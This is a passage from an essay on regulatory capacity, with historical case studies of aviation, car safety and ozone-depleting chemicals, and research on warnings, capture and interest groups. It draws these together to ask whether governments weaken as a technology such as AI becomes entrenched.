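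The FAA had ample legal authority throughout. It could have refused the certificate or taken back the safety documents, and it eventually grounded the aircraft with a single order. Financial regulators in 2008 had no comparable power over AIG's swaps, which helps explain why they had to wait almost two years for a new law, while the FAA could act within days of the second crash.

The FAA's greatest weakness was its lack of political independence. Its managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour several times, and its penalties were too small to matter to the company. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion. The crashes made the FAA more willing to confront Boeing, but there is too little evidence from earlier decades to say how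 independent it once was.

Airlines could fly other aircraft while the MAX was grounded, though at considerable cost, but the FAA had no substitute for Boeing's 1,500 delegates. After 2019 it withdrew their authority over particular tasks, but it could not have certified Boeing's aircraft without them. The FAA already depended heavily on Boeing's delegates in 1993, long before Boeing designed the MAX.

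## Car safety: intervention after sixty years of dependence

Collingridge chose 1908 as a year when people could still easily have changed the car. Americans had about 198,000 registered motor vehicles that year, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). Congress first gave a federal agency power over the safety of all new cars in 1966, when there were 94 million registered vehicles. The law passed unanimously, so deep entrenchment does not always rule out intervention.

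### A country built around the car

By 1965 the United States had 98.5 million licensed drivers, about half its population. Since 1956 the federal government had been paying 90% of the cost of the interstate highways, and millions of families had bought houses in suburbs where it was impractical to get to work or the shops without a car. Carmaking was the largest part of the private sector. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) cites a Senate report which found that one in six Americans worked in making, supplying or servicing vehicles. The industry had everything on Callander's list of what makes an interest group powerful: money, numbers, a product the public loved, and dealers and garages in every district.

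Federal safety authority barely existed. A 1964 law let the government set standards for the cars it bought, but no federal rule stopped a company from selling the public a car whose rigid steering column would impale the driver in a head-on crash. The states licensed drivers and policed the roads. *Road manslaughter—or just the cost of progress?* describes how officials at first blamed crashes on a lack of knowledge and skill, so they tried to improve drivers.

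### From crash research to the 1966 Act

Hugh De Haven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War, published a study in 1942 of people who had lived through falls from great heights. He concluded that the body can withstand enormous forces if something spreads them out. At Cornell University his group later applied the idea to cars, using police and medical reports to find out which parts of the interior injured people. This work undermined the industry's best defence, the fact that drivers cause most crashes, by showing that a car's design helps determine who survives them.

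In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety and singled out General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader's personal life, and in March 1966 its president, James Roche, apologised for this at a televised Senate hearing. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September.

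The scandal probably sped up the law, but road deaths had also risen by 40% between 1961 and 1966, and the death rate per mile had risen after falling for decades.

The Act created the agency that in 1970 became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency could set standards for all new vehicles, provided the standards were practicable and objective and met a need for safety. Congress wanted it to make companies develop equipment they otherwise would not have, and to treat cost as secondary. The power to order recalls of defective cars was almost an afterthought. The first standards had to be based on existing ones, so manufacturers already knew how to meet them.

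### How much the law achieved

| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 12,155 | 25.54 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 2010 | 32,999 | 1.11 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

These FHWA figures are weaker evidence for regulation than they appear, because the death rate fell almost as fast before the Act as after it. It fell by an average of 3.3% a year from 1920 to 1966 and 3.6% a year from 1966 to 2010. Better roads, better medical care and more experienced drivers could explain much of the fall in both periods.

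At the 1966 death rate, the driving Americans did in 1980 would have killed about 84,000 people, 33,000 more than it did. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, estimate for NHTSA that safety technology saved about 4,600 lives that year. They attribute only 1,502 of these to the federal standards and the rest to manufacturers' voluntary improvements. The standards therefore account for under 5% of the 33,000. Their share grew as old cars left the roads and more people wore seat belts, and by 2019 the standards were saving 27,723 lives a year.

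NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, a press release about this research, credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, but that total includes the voluntary improvements. The yearly estimates of Simons and colleagues add up to about 552,000 for the standards alone.

An earlier NHTSA study estimated that without the safety technologies it examined, the death rate for people in cars and light trucks would have fallen from 4.61 in 1960 to 2.18 in 2002. The actual rate in 2002 was 1.25. Mashaw and Harfst stress that nearly three-quarters of the fall would therefore have happened anyway. But by the same figures, the technologies prevented over two-fifths of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in 2002.

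The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (reprinted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He thought this was because people drive less carefully when they feel better protected, and his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) reported evidence that risk-taking had increased. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman thought extra deaths among people outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it.

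Most replies rejected Peltzman's claim that riskier driving completely offset the benefits of safer cars. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them unstable. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but far too little to cancel the engineering gains. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated his model with richer data and found little or no offset.

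But the dispute continues. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that most estimates of safety devices' effects are biased. Crash tests suggest that seat belts cut the risk of death by 45%, but careful drivers are more likely to wear them, and police records leave out the crashes that drivers avoided. Their 2006 study with Fred Mannering also found that riskier driving seemed to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes. The standards very probably saved many lives, but the official totals could be substantially wrong.

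### Drivers reject the interlock

NHTSA's most ambitious early rule required *passive restraints*, such as airbags, which protect people automatically. In 1972 a court upheld much of the rule but sent it back because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummies precisely enough. The decision left in place the *ignition interlock*, an alternative that Ford had championed and NHTSA had opposed, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

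Manufacturers fitted interlocks to their 1974 models, and drivers hated them. Safety advocates estimated that the device might save 10,000 lives a year, but so many people complained to Congress that in October 1974 it banned interlocks, along with any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Congress also gave itself a veto over similar future rules, but the veto later proved unconstitutional.

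In this case drivers, rather than the industry, blocked the regulator, over a device that added a few seconds to each trip. They had accepted safer steering columns and door locks, which required nothing of them. But their resistance didn't last. States began to require seat belt use in 1984, and NHTSA found that the largest gains in lives saved came with those laws.

Airbags took even longer. The Carter administration issued a new passive-restraint rule in 1977, the Reagan administration rescinded it in 1981, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the rescission was arbitrary. NHTSA brought the rule back the next year, but it didn't noticeably affect the cost of cars until the early 1990s, about twenty years after the first court case.

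### From standards to recalls

Mashaw and Harfst argue that these defeats changed the agency. It lost six of its first ten court cases over standards, partly because judges wanted real-world evidence that equipment would work before companies had to install it. Judges were much more favorable to the agency on recalls, and in 1974 Congress strengthened its recall powers in the same law that banned the interlock. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and 39 million from 1976 to 1980, while no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986. Shifting from standards to recalls was a poor trade for safety, because a later survey found that vehicle failures caused only 2.4% of crashes.

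*Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013) disputes both the retreat and its cause. The agency did issue fewer final rules, falling from 49 a year in its first decade to 19 a year in its second. But it averaged 56 a year in the four years after its 1972 court defeats, and proposed rules dropped sharply only after Congress banned the interlock. The recall totals also include recalls that manufacturers started themselves. Coglianese thinks more likely causes are falling budgets, falling public support, and the agency having fewer standards left to write once it had covered brakes, windscreens and mirrors.

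Coglianese is probably right about the timing, and a falling count of new rules is weak evidence of erosion. But NHTSA seems to have lost some capacity. By 1978 lawyers and cost-benefit analysts had taken over much of the engineers' influence, and under Reagan nearly a third of the professional staff left. Raymond Peck, a former coal lobbyist who ran the agency from 1981 to 1983, kept sending back a proposal for child-seat hooks costing a dollar a car and asking for a 97-cent design. When NHTSA returned to making rules around 2000, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing.

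Growing dependence is harder to blame for this erosion, because Americans already depended heavily on cars in 1966, when the agency was at its most ambitious. By 1981, however, carmakers were losing sales and jobs at a record rate, and Reagan had promised to relieve them of regulation. An industry in trouble can be harder to regulate than a rich one, because voters fear for its workers.

### Why late action was possible

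About 604,000 people died on American roads from 1950 to 1965. The country could survive losses on that scale, and each crash gave researchers another chance to learn how people were killed.

Congress also didn't have to take anyone's car away, because the standards applied only to new vehicles and owners could replace their old ones when they chose. But this made the standards slow to work. Mashaw and Harfst note that a new standard takes six to eight years to have much effect, and decades to reach every car on the road. That delay is tolerable when a danger kills at a fairly steady rate, but such a slow remedy would be useless against a danger that grows within months.

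Americans' dependence on cars kept growing. They drove more than three and a half times as far in 2024 as in 1966. Slightly more people died in crashes in 1980 than in 1966, even though the death rate per mile was much lower. The Act made each mile safer but did not change the suburbs, the highways or the need to drive.

### The four questions in 1950, 1966 and 1980

| | 1950 | 1966 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
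| Knowledge | A few researchers, no federal regulator | Enough to begin | Much more data and experience |
| Legal authority | Almost none | Broad power over new vehicles | Still broad, but harder to use |
| Political independence | No agency to have any | Strong | Weak |
| Tolerable substitute | Possible, but rarely on sale | The same cars with safer parts | Airbags and automatic belts |

Between 1950 and 1966 the number of vehicles nearly doubled, yet the government became much better able to intervene. The extra years brought safer alternatives as well as knowledge. NHTSA later credited 18 car technologies with saving lives, and manufacturers had introduced every one of them before a standard required it, so regulators could often point to a car that already had the technology.

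By 1980 the agency knew more than it had in 1966, and General Motors had sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s. The agency had also kept most of its legal powers, but its staff had become wary of using them after the interlock and the court defeats. If the agency of 1966 had known as much about airbags, it would probably have pushed harder for them.

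## The ozone layer: when delay was used well and when it was wasted

Car safety regulators could usually require equipment that some manufacturer was already selling, but when scientists first warned that common industrial chemicals might destroy the ozone layer, many users of those chemicals had no substitute. Between 1974 and 1990, companies worked on substitutes when they expected governments to restrict the old chemicals, and largely stopped when they didn't.

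### How CFCs destroy ozone

*Chlorofluorocarbons* (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They are cheap, don't burn and aren't poisonous. Manufacturers used them to cool fridges and car air conditioners, propel deodorant out of spray cans, blow bubbles into insulating foam and clean circuit boards. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and harm crops. CFCs damage it in four steps:

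1. CFCs escape from cans, fridges and foam. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where most ozone is.
2. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂).
4. The chlorine atom then loses its extra oxygen atom and can attack another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy a very large number of them.

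Some CFCs survive for more than a century, so the damage continues long after people stop releasing them.

### The aerosol scare, 1974 to 1980

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in 1974, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious danger, but asked officials to wait two or three years for that research. DuPont also warned that industries relying on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

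Consumers acted early, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other large companies followed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. American CFC consumption fell by half, and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith's (1998) study of the ethics of the company's strategy. Most European governments did much less, but world CFC production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983.

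The scare also made DuPont look for substitutes. The company identified a chlorine-free refrigerant called HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Also in 1980, the EPA proposed extending its rules to other uses of CFCs and eventually banning them all.

### The wasted years

The pressure then disappeared. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from the 16% it had given a few years earlier to 2–4%. The Reagan administration was reluctant to add new regulation, and the public had lost interest once CFCs were gone from American spray cans. DuPont stopped funding its work on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more.

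It was reasonable to wait for better science before banning CFCs. Resources' *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem* argues this, but acknowledges that nobody knew when the damage might become irreversible. Companies could have used the time to test substitutes. Instead, people bought more fridges, car air conditioners and foam, and by 1986 world CFC production was back at its mid-1970s level.

The lull probably delayed substitutes by several years. In a September 1986 statement, DuPont estimated that, with the right incentives, it could take about five years to get substitutes on sale in volume. Most of that time would go on toxicity tests, new factories and redesigned equipment. DuPont had published its list of promising compounds in 1980, so if it had begun this work then, some substitutes might have been ready by 1985. They would still have needed a law to create demand, since customers had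 no other reason to pay more.

Diplomats and scientists used the early 1980s better. Governments decided in 1981 to draft a treaty, and from 1984 about 150 scientists worked on a large international assessment of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs, which disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. American officials who urged the Senate to ratify it described it as a possible framework for later controls (papers held by the Reagan Library, 2024), and negotiators used it that way within two years.

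### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish a result so hard to believe. American and Japanese satellites had missed the loss because programmers had set the computers to reject readings so far below what the models predicted. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the chief American negotiator, Benedick (2005), recalls that most scientists still thought the hole was an anomaly that might have natural causes.

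The hole nevertheless revived the threat of regulation. In 1986 EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up. DuPont's own scientists calculated that continued growth in production would cause significant ozone loss, and one of them thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. That September DuPont announced its support for international limits.

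DuPont also had commercial reasons. CFCs made up only 2% of its sales and earned poor profits. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. But hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs were freely available. An international agreement would create the market and bind DuPont's European rivals too.

Those rivals resisted longer. Benedick's team once came across an official European Community negotiating instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Even so, in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century.

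In early 1988 DuPont told a group of senators that deeper cuts in CFCs would be "unwarranted". In March an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter, and that CFCs were to blame. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Its executives said that only the science had mattered in the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont also expected tighter rules and had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. It left the market slowly and was still selling some CFCs in 1995, partly at the US government's request.

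### Which came first, the rules or the substitutes?

Edward Parson, a historian of the treaty, argues that companies made the advances that proved substitutes workable only after governments had decided on the 50% cut, and that they did so because of the threat of regulation. The blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011) reprints this argument with a reply from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. He considers the argument greatly overstated because DuPont had patented its process for HFC-134a years earlier. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke describes technology and politics as making each other possible.

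Pielke is right that chemists knew of a good candidate long before the treaty. But a fridge maker can't fill a compressor with a patent, and the expensive work of turning HFC-134a into a product came later. DuPont's spending on substitutes suggests what prompted it:

| Period | Threat of regulation | DuPont's spending on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Strong | $3–4 million a year (Smith) or about $14 million a year (Falkner) |
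| Early 1980s | Weak | Nothing |
| Around 1985 | Rising | $5 million |
| 1988 | Treaty signed | Over $30 million |
| 1989 | Treaty in force | Over $45 million |

The higher figure for the 1970s comes from *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), which puts the total for the second half of the decade at about $70 million. Smith and Falkner disagree widely about that period, but both describe work that lapsed and then resumed. Even the 1980 patent came from research that DuPont began during the aerosol scare.

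The scientific evidence weakened and strengthened at about the same times as the threat of regulation, so the table can't fully separate their effects. DuPont's own explanation suggests that regulation mattered more. In its 1986 statement, the company still saw no immediate danger from CFCs, and said substitutes were lacking because neither the market nor regulatory policy had given companies a reason to develop them.

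Once the treaty existed, progress was fast. Thirteen producers worldwide pooled their toxicity tests while competing to reach the market first. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone* reported that in 1988 the industry expected no commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, but that DuPont announced that September that it would start in 1990. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed their manufacturing so that the boards needed no cleaning, rather than wait for a new chemical.

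Substitutes also changed what DuPont wanted from governments. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out, and President Bush then moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. But DuPont had invested in HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs but still contain chlorine, and it fought proposals to ban many of them.

Falkner cautions that companies helped shape the rules they responded to. Governments never seriously considered doing their own research on substitutes, so they relied on the producers to tell them what was possible. Smith shows how risky that was. While DuPont opposed regulation, it argued that substitutes for important uses didn't exist. When it wanted a treaty, it argued that it could develop them, and when it wanted to keep selling CFCs, it argued that the substitutes weren't ready for every use.

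### A treaty that could tighten

The negotiators expected to learn more, so they designed the Montreal Protocol to change. Independent panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs at least every four years. The member countries can then use the treaty's *adjustment* clause to speed up the phase-out of any chemical it already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that meets some further conditions can decide. The new schedule binds every member without further ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

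The panels' first assessment, in 1989, found the original cuts inadequate. The next year, in London, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries, whose use of CFCs was growing fast and which might otherwise have stayed out of the treaty. The treaty first covered eight chemicals and now covers more than 90. Governments' power to act grew along with their knowledge, whereas Callander's regulators lose power as they learn.

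Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the UN's last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. This year's hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years because of unusual weather, but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, reports that it would have been larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as abundant as in 2000.

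The treaty also has a weak spot in its exemption for CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators expected little to escape and this use to decline, but it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that about 3.6% escapes, compared with the 0.5% that experts had assumed, and that this could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Even an institution that has worked well for decades can lose knowledge if nobody pays for its instruments, and monitoring of the ozone layer is getting worse. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that scientists are losing the ability to track the recovery. In November the treaty's members failed to agree on how to set up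 new monitoring stations.

### An unusually favourable case

Governments had several advantages in 1987 that they may lack with other problems. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, and the largest could give up CFCs without much effect on its profits. A proposed international agreement on AI, by contrast, would restrict the main product of several leading companies. CFCs also made up little of a fridge's price, so buyers would hardly notice a more expensive refrigerant. Maxwell and Briscoe expect action on climate change to meet more resistance, because its costs will fall heavily on particular groups.

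Substitutes were also feasible, because chemists already knew which molecules to try. Companies needed years of testing and construction more than new discoveries. The threat of regulation can speed up that kind of work, but it may achieve much less where nobody knows how to build a substitute.

The damage to ozone also built up slowly enough to correct, though this was partly luck. Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone, then crossed an unexpected threshold, and ozone began collapsing every spring. An official watching only for gradual damage would have had no warning. The collapse happened over an almost uninhabited continent, and people had time to respond before losses elsewhere became severe.

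### The four questions in 1975, 1982 and 1987

In 1975 officials had a plausible theory but no measured loss of ozone. The federal government had little clear authority over CFCs, though Congress passed a law on toxic chemicals the following year. Politicians were independent enough to act against DuPont's wishes, and consumers helped by turning against CFC sprays before they acted. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans but not in most fridges.

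By 1982 scientists knew more, but their latest results made the danger look smaller. The EPA had the authority to restrict American CFC production and had proposed using it, but its political leaders were unwilling. No international body could restrict production elsewhere. DuPont had a list of possible substitutes but had stopped developing them, which made it harder for the government to restrict the use of CFCs in fridges and foam.

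In 1987 scientists had measured the ozone hole but disagreed about its cause. The Montreal Protocol created the international authority that had been missing. American negotiators were independent enough to press for it despite opposition inside their government, while European officials stayed much closer to their chemical companies. Substitutes for many uses of CFCs were about five years from the market, but the treaty gave companies more than a decade to halve production.

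## What surveys of many technologies show

Governments handled ozone depletion fairly well and derivatives badly, and people on either side of the argument could find more cases that support them. Surveys that cover dozens of technologies are harder to slant, and so are figures on regulators' staff and budgets.

### Decades between warning and action

The best-known survey is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Its 34 case studies include asbestos, leaded petrol, mad cow disease and the pesticide DDT. The editors of the first volume asked their authors when scientists gave the first credible warning, what officials did about it, what that cost, and what others could learn from it.

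*More or less precaution?*, the chapter on the causes of delay in the European Environment Agency's second volume, describes the usual gap between warning and action as "decades-long". British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, and Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Senior public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but the industry kept a near-monopoly on research into it until the 1970s. Action on CFCs was quicker, with the Montreal Protocol coming thirteen years after the first warning.

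Officials acted fast on a few hazards, including vinyl chloride, which factories use to make plastic, and DES, a drug doctors gave to pregnant women. Between four and seven cases of a very rare cancer were enough to prompt action. Doctors could count the victims and trace the cause, which is much harder when a product slightly raises the rate of a common disease.

The chapter lists seven recurring causes of delay. Four concern the handling of evidence: people misunderstood what precaution meant, found complex biological systems hard to analyse, demanded scientific proof before acting, and miscalculated costs and benefits. The other three concern power: companies fought restrictions, politicians and investors thought in the short term, and officials seldom involved the public as a counterweight. The preface to the 2001 volume, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary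 decision‑making*, suggests that a lack of political will mattered more than a lack of trusted information. In terms of the four questions, political independence failed more often than knowledge.

But power also affects what officials know. When the leaded petrol industry paid for nearly all the research on its product, regulators had hardly any other evidence. Public money doesn't automatically fill this gap. The EU spent €28.5 billion on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology research over two decades, and only about 3% of that went to studying possible hazards.

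### Why a collection of disasters misleads

The agency chose its first 14 cases from well-known hazards. The second volume's editors consulted the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental and occupational health scientists, among others, and picked authors who had already studied their cases extensively. That produced well-informed histories, but most of the cases are failures, and only five of the 34 describe precautionary action.

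Suppose 100 technologies turn out to be dangerous and regulators control 80 of them early. Those 80 do little harm, so few people remember them. A researcher who collects famous disasters will draw on the other 20 and find that regulators were late every time. The list of causes has the same weakness, because companies may have fought regulation just as hard in the 80 successes, as DuPont did for a while over CFCs. Their opposition alone therefore can't explain the failures. Hindsight also makes the delays look more foolish than they were, because officials in 1925 had to pick out the correct warning from many that later proved wrong.

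The agency knew of this gap. For the 2001 volume, its editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and found 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from a handful of books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had imposed some measure and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected danger didn't exist.

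Four of the 88 cases passed: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize blight in the American South. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, and the science was still unsettled for another third. Most of the others were alarms that regulators never acted on, or cases where the critics had defined the risk too narrowly or the remedy had created a new risk.

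Four false alarms in 88 cases makes regulators look more accurate than the evidence warrants. A case counts as a false alarm only if there is strong proof of safety, which scientists can rarely give, so some of the unsettled cases may well be false alarms too. Among the settled cases alone, there were roughly 29 real dangers and four false alarms. Regulators could evidently tell some bad warnings from good ones, since they ignored the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. However, the American response to swine flu, one of the four false alarms, led to some deaths.

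None of this shows whether institutions got weaker while they waited. The United States had no federal environmental regulator in 1925, but had one by the time it began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s. The delay did enormous harm, but the government was better able to act by the end of it.

### What the numbers measure

Political scientists have tried to measure the capacity of whole states. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, distinguish three parts of it: raising revenue, keeping order and administering policy. They treat capacity as not directly observable and use a statistical model to infer it from 21 indicators. The resulting index covers 177 countries from 1960 to 2015, according to Our World in Data (2026).

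An index like this is good for telling Denmark from Somalia but a poor guide to whether Denmark's regulators keep up with the industries they oversee. If nobody in a government understood how a new technology works, the country's score would hardly change as long as the government still collected taxes and kept order very well. The series also ends before governments had to deal with modern AI.

*Regulators' Budget* (Febrizio and Warren, 2020) compiles the staff and spending of American federal regulators from 1960 onwards. Total staff rose from 57,109 in 1960 to 146,408 in 1980 and 277,700 in 2019. Most of the growth since 1980 is in homeland security, a category that includes airport screeners and border officers, so total staff is a poor measure of how much regulatory capacity expanded. Without homeland security, staff grew from about 111,000 in 1980 to 127,000 in 2019, and patent office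 staff account for more than half of that increase.

The agencies that oversee particular technologies went in different directions:

| Agency | Staff, 1980 | Staff, 2000 | Staff, 2019 | Change in spending after inflation, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA (regulatory work only) | 6,251 | 6,319 | 5,628 | +83% |
| NHTSA (car safety) | 917 | 612 | 523 | +48% |
| Federal Communications Commission | 2,216 | 1,925 | 1,422 | +93% |
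| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 3,114 | 2,735 | 2,862 | −22% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 13,045 | 17,310 | 13,656 | +35% |
| Food and Drug Administration | 8,045 | 8,900 | 15,903 | +481% |
| CFTC (futures and swaps) | 459 | 556 | 657 | +430% |

Four of the seven agencies had fewer people in 2019 than in 1980, although three of those four spent more. The extra money may have bought better-paid specialists, equipment or outside contractors, but the totals don't show which. The Food and Drug Administration is the main exception, partly because it charges fees to the companies it regulates. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget* notes that agencies with such fees have generally grown faster than those that rely on general funds. Fees pay for experts, but they also make a regulator's budget depend partly on the industry it regulates.

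More recently, regulators' staffing and budgets have fallen, at least in finance. In March 2026, congressional auditors found that attrition and White House job cuts had shrunk the SEC's staff by nearly a fifth since 2025, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump*. Reg Report's *DOGE cuts to FDIC workforce live on in ’26 operating budget* (2025) reports that the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, cut its 2026 budget by 16.4% after similar staff reductions.

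The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget for a New Era* (2024) acknowledges flaws in the staffing series. The series leaves out the tax service and the agency that runs Medicare, though both write rules that change how companies behave. Staff also copied the figures from budget documents by hand, which can introduce mistakes.

A more serious problem is that headcounts don't distinguish lawyers from software engineers. They also leave out industry's staff. The FAA's total, for example, doesn't show how far Boeing's delegates outnumbered the engineers who supervised them. Nobody seems to have long-term data on regulators' technical expertise relative to industry's, which would best test the erosion argument.

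### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members. Over 23 years, the office wrote about 750 reports on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped its funding of about $20 million a year. Critics thought its reports took too long to help with legislation and duplicated work others could do.

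Congress lost knowledge here but kept all its legal authority. It didn't repeal the law that created the office, so a later Congress could have reopened it with a single budget line. The office closed more because the new majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending than because of pressure from any technology industry. This kind of loss can happen early or late in a technology's development, and the regulatory staffing series doesn't include it because the office advised legislators and didn't regulate anyone.

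### Do interest groups pile up?

The economist Mancur Olson theorised that the passage of time itself causes the damage. He started by observing that small groups organise more easily than large ones. If a rule costs each of 60 million shoppers £1 a year and gives 20 companies £3 million each, the companies will pay lobbyists to keep it, but hardly any shopper will write a letter to get rid of it.

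In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson added that such groups take a long time to form but seldom disband. A country that stays stable for generations therefore accumulates them. Each defends its own share, bargaining slows down, and the country becomes worse at adopting new methods and moving money and workers to where they would be more useful. Olson thought this helped explain why Germany and Japan grew so much faster than Britain after 1945. Dictatorship, war and occupation had eliminated many of the old groups in Germany and Japan, while those in Britain had survived.

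The evidence for this is mixed. *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman, 2007) reviews more than 50 tests, including statistical comparisons between countries and histories of single countries. Heckelman notes that Olson's book has had a "decidedly mixed reaction" from economic historians. Researchers can't count influence directly, so they often use the number of years since a country's last great upheaval instead. But a country rebuilding after a war tends to grow fast anyway. In 1997, Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer tried a more direct measure, using surveys from 29 market economies, and found no clear link between group membership and economic growth.

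Even if Olson was right about growth, his theory doesn't clearly predict what a long wait for superintelligence would do. AI companies and their customers could become one more entrenched group, as Callander fears. But doctors, lawyers and unions are already entrenched, and many have reasons to keep AI out of their work. A society with many such groups might be slow to restrain AI and also slow to depend on it. The process he describes also takes generations, so the gap between 2029 and 2046 may be too short for it to matter much.

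### How much of regulation is captured?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) cites this theory in its case for deregulation, along with research showing that heavily regulated industries have fewer start-ups and that their large firms are less likely to close. Those findings fit Stigler's theory, but they would also appear if no industry had captured its regulators, because safety paperwork costs a small firm proportionally more than a large one.

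Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think people diagnose regulatory capture far too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection they edited, they say a claim of capture should give a defensible account of what the public interest required, then show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry and that deliberate action by the industry caused the shift. Evidence that an agency did something a company likes is not enough to establish any of these. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, in which the industry gets its way on some things but the public still benefits overall. They find that capture is often weak, and that governments can limit it, for example by paying someone to argue the consumers' side before the regulator.

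Christopher Carrigan's chapter in the book shows why the distinction matters. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, many people blamed capture for the failures of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling. Carrigan argues that politicians had told the agency to collect oil revenue as well as enforce safety, and for years had cared mainly about the revenue, a priority that better protection against lobbyists would not have changed.

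Carpenter and Moss's cases aren't a random sample either, so they can't show what share of agencies an industry has captured. They do establish that influence comes in degrees and that institutions can resist it, so a regulator left alone with an industry for twenty years won't necessarily end up serving that industry's interests.

### Falling behind

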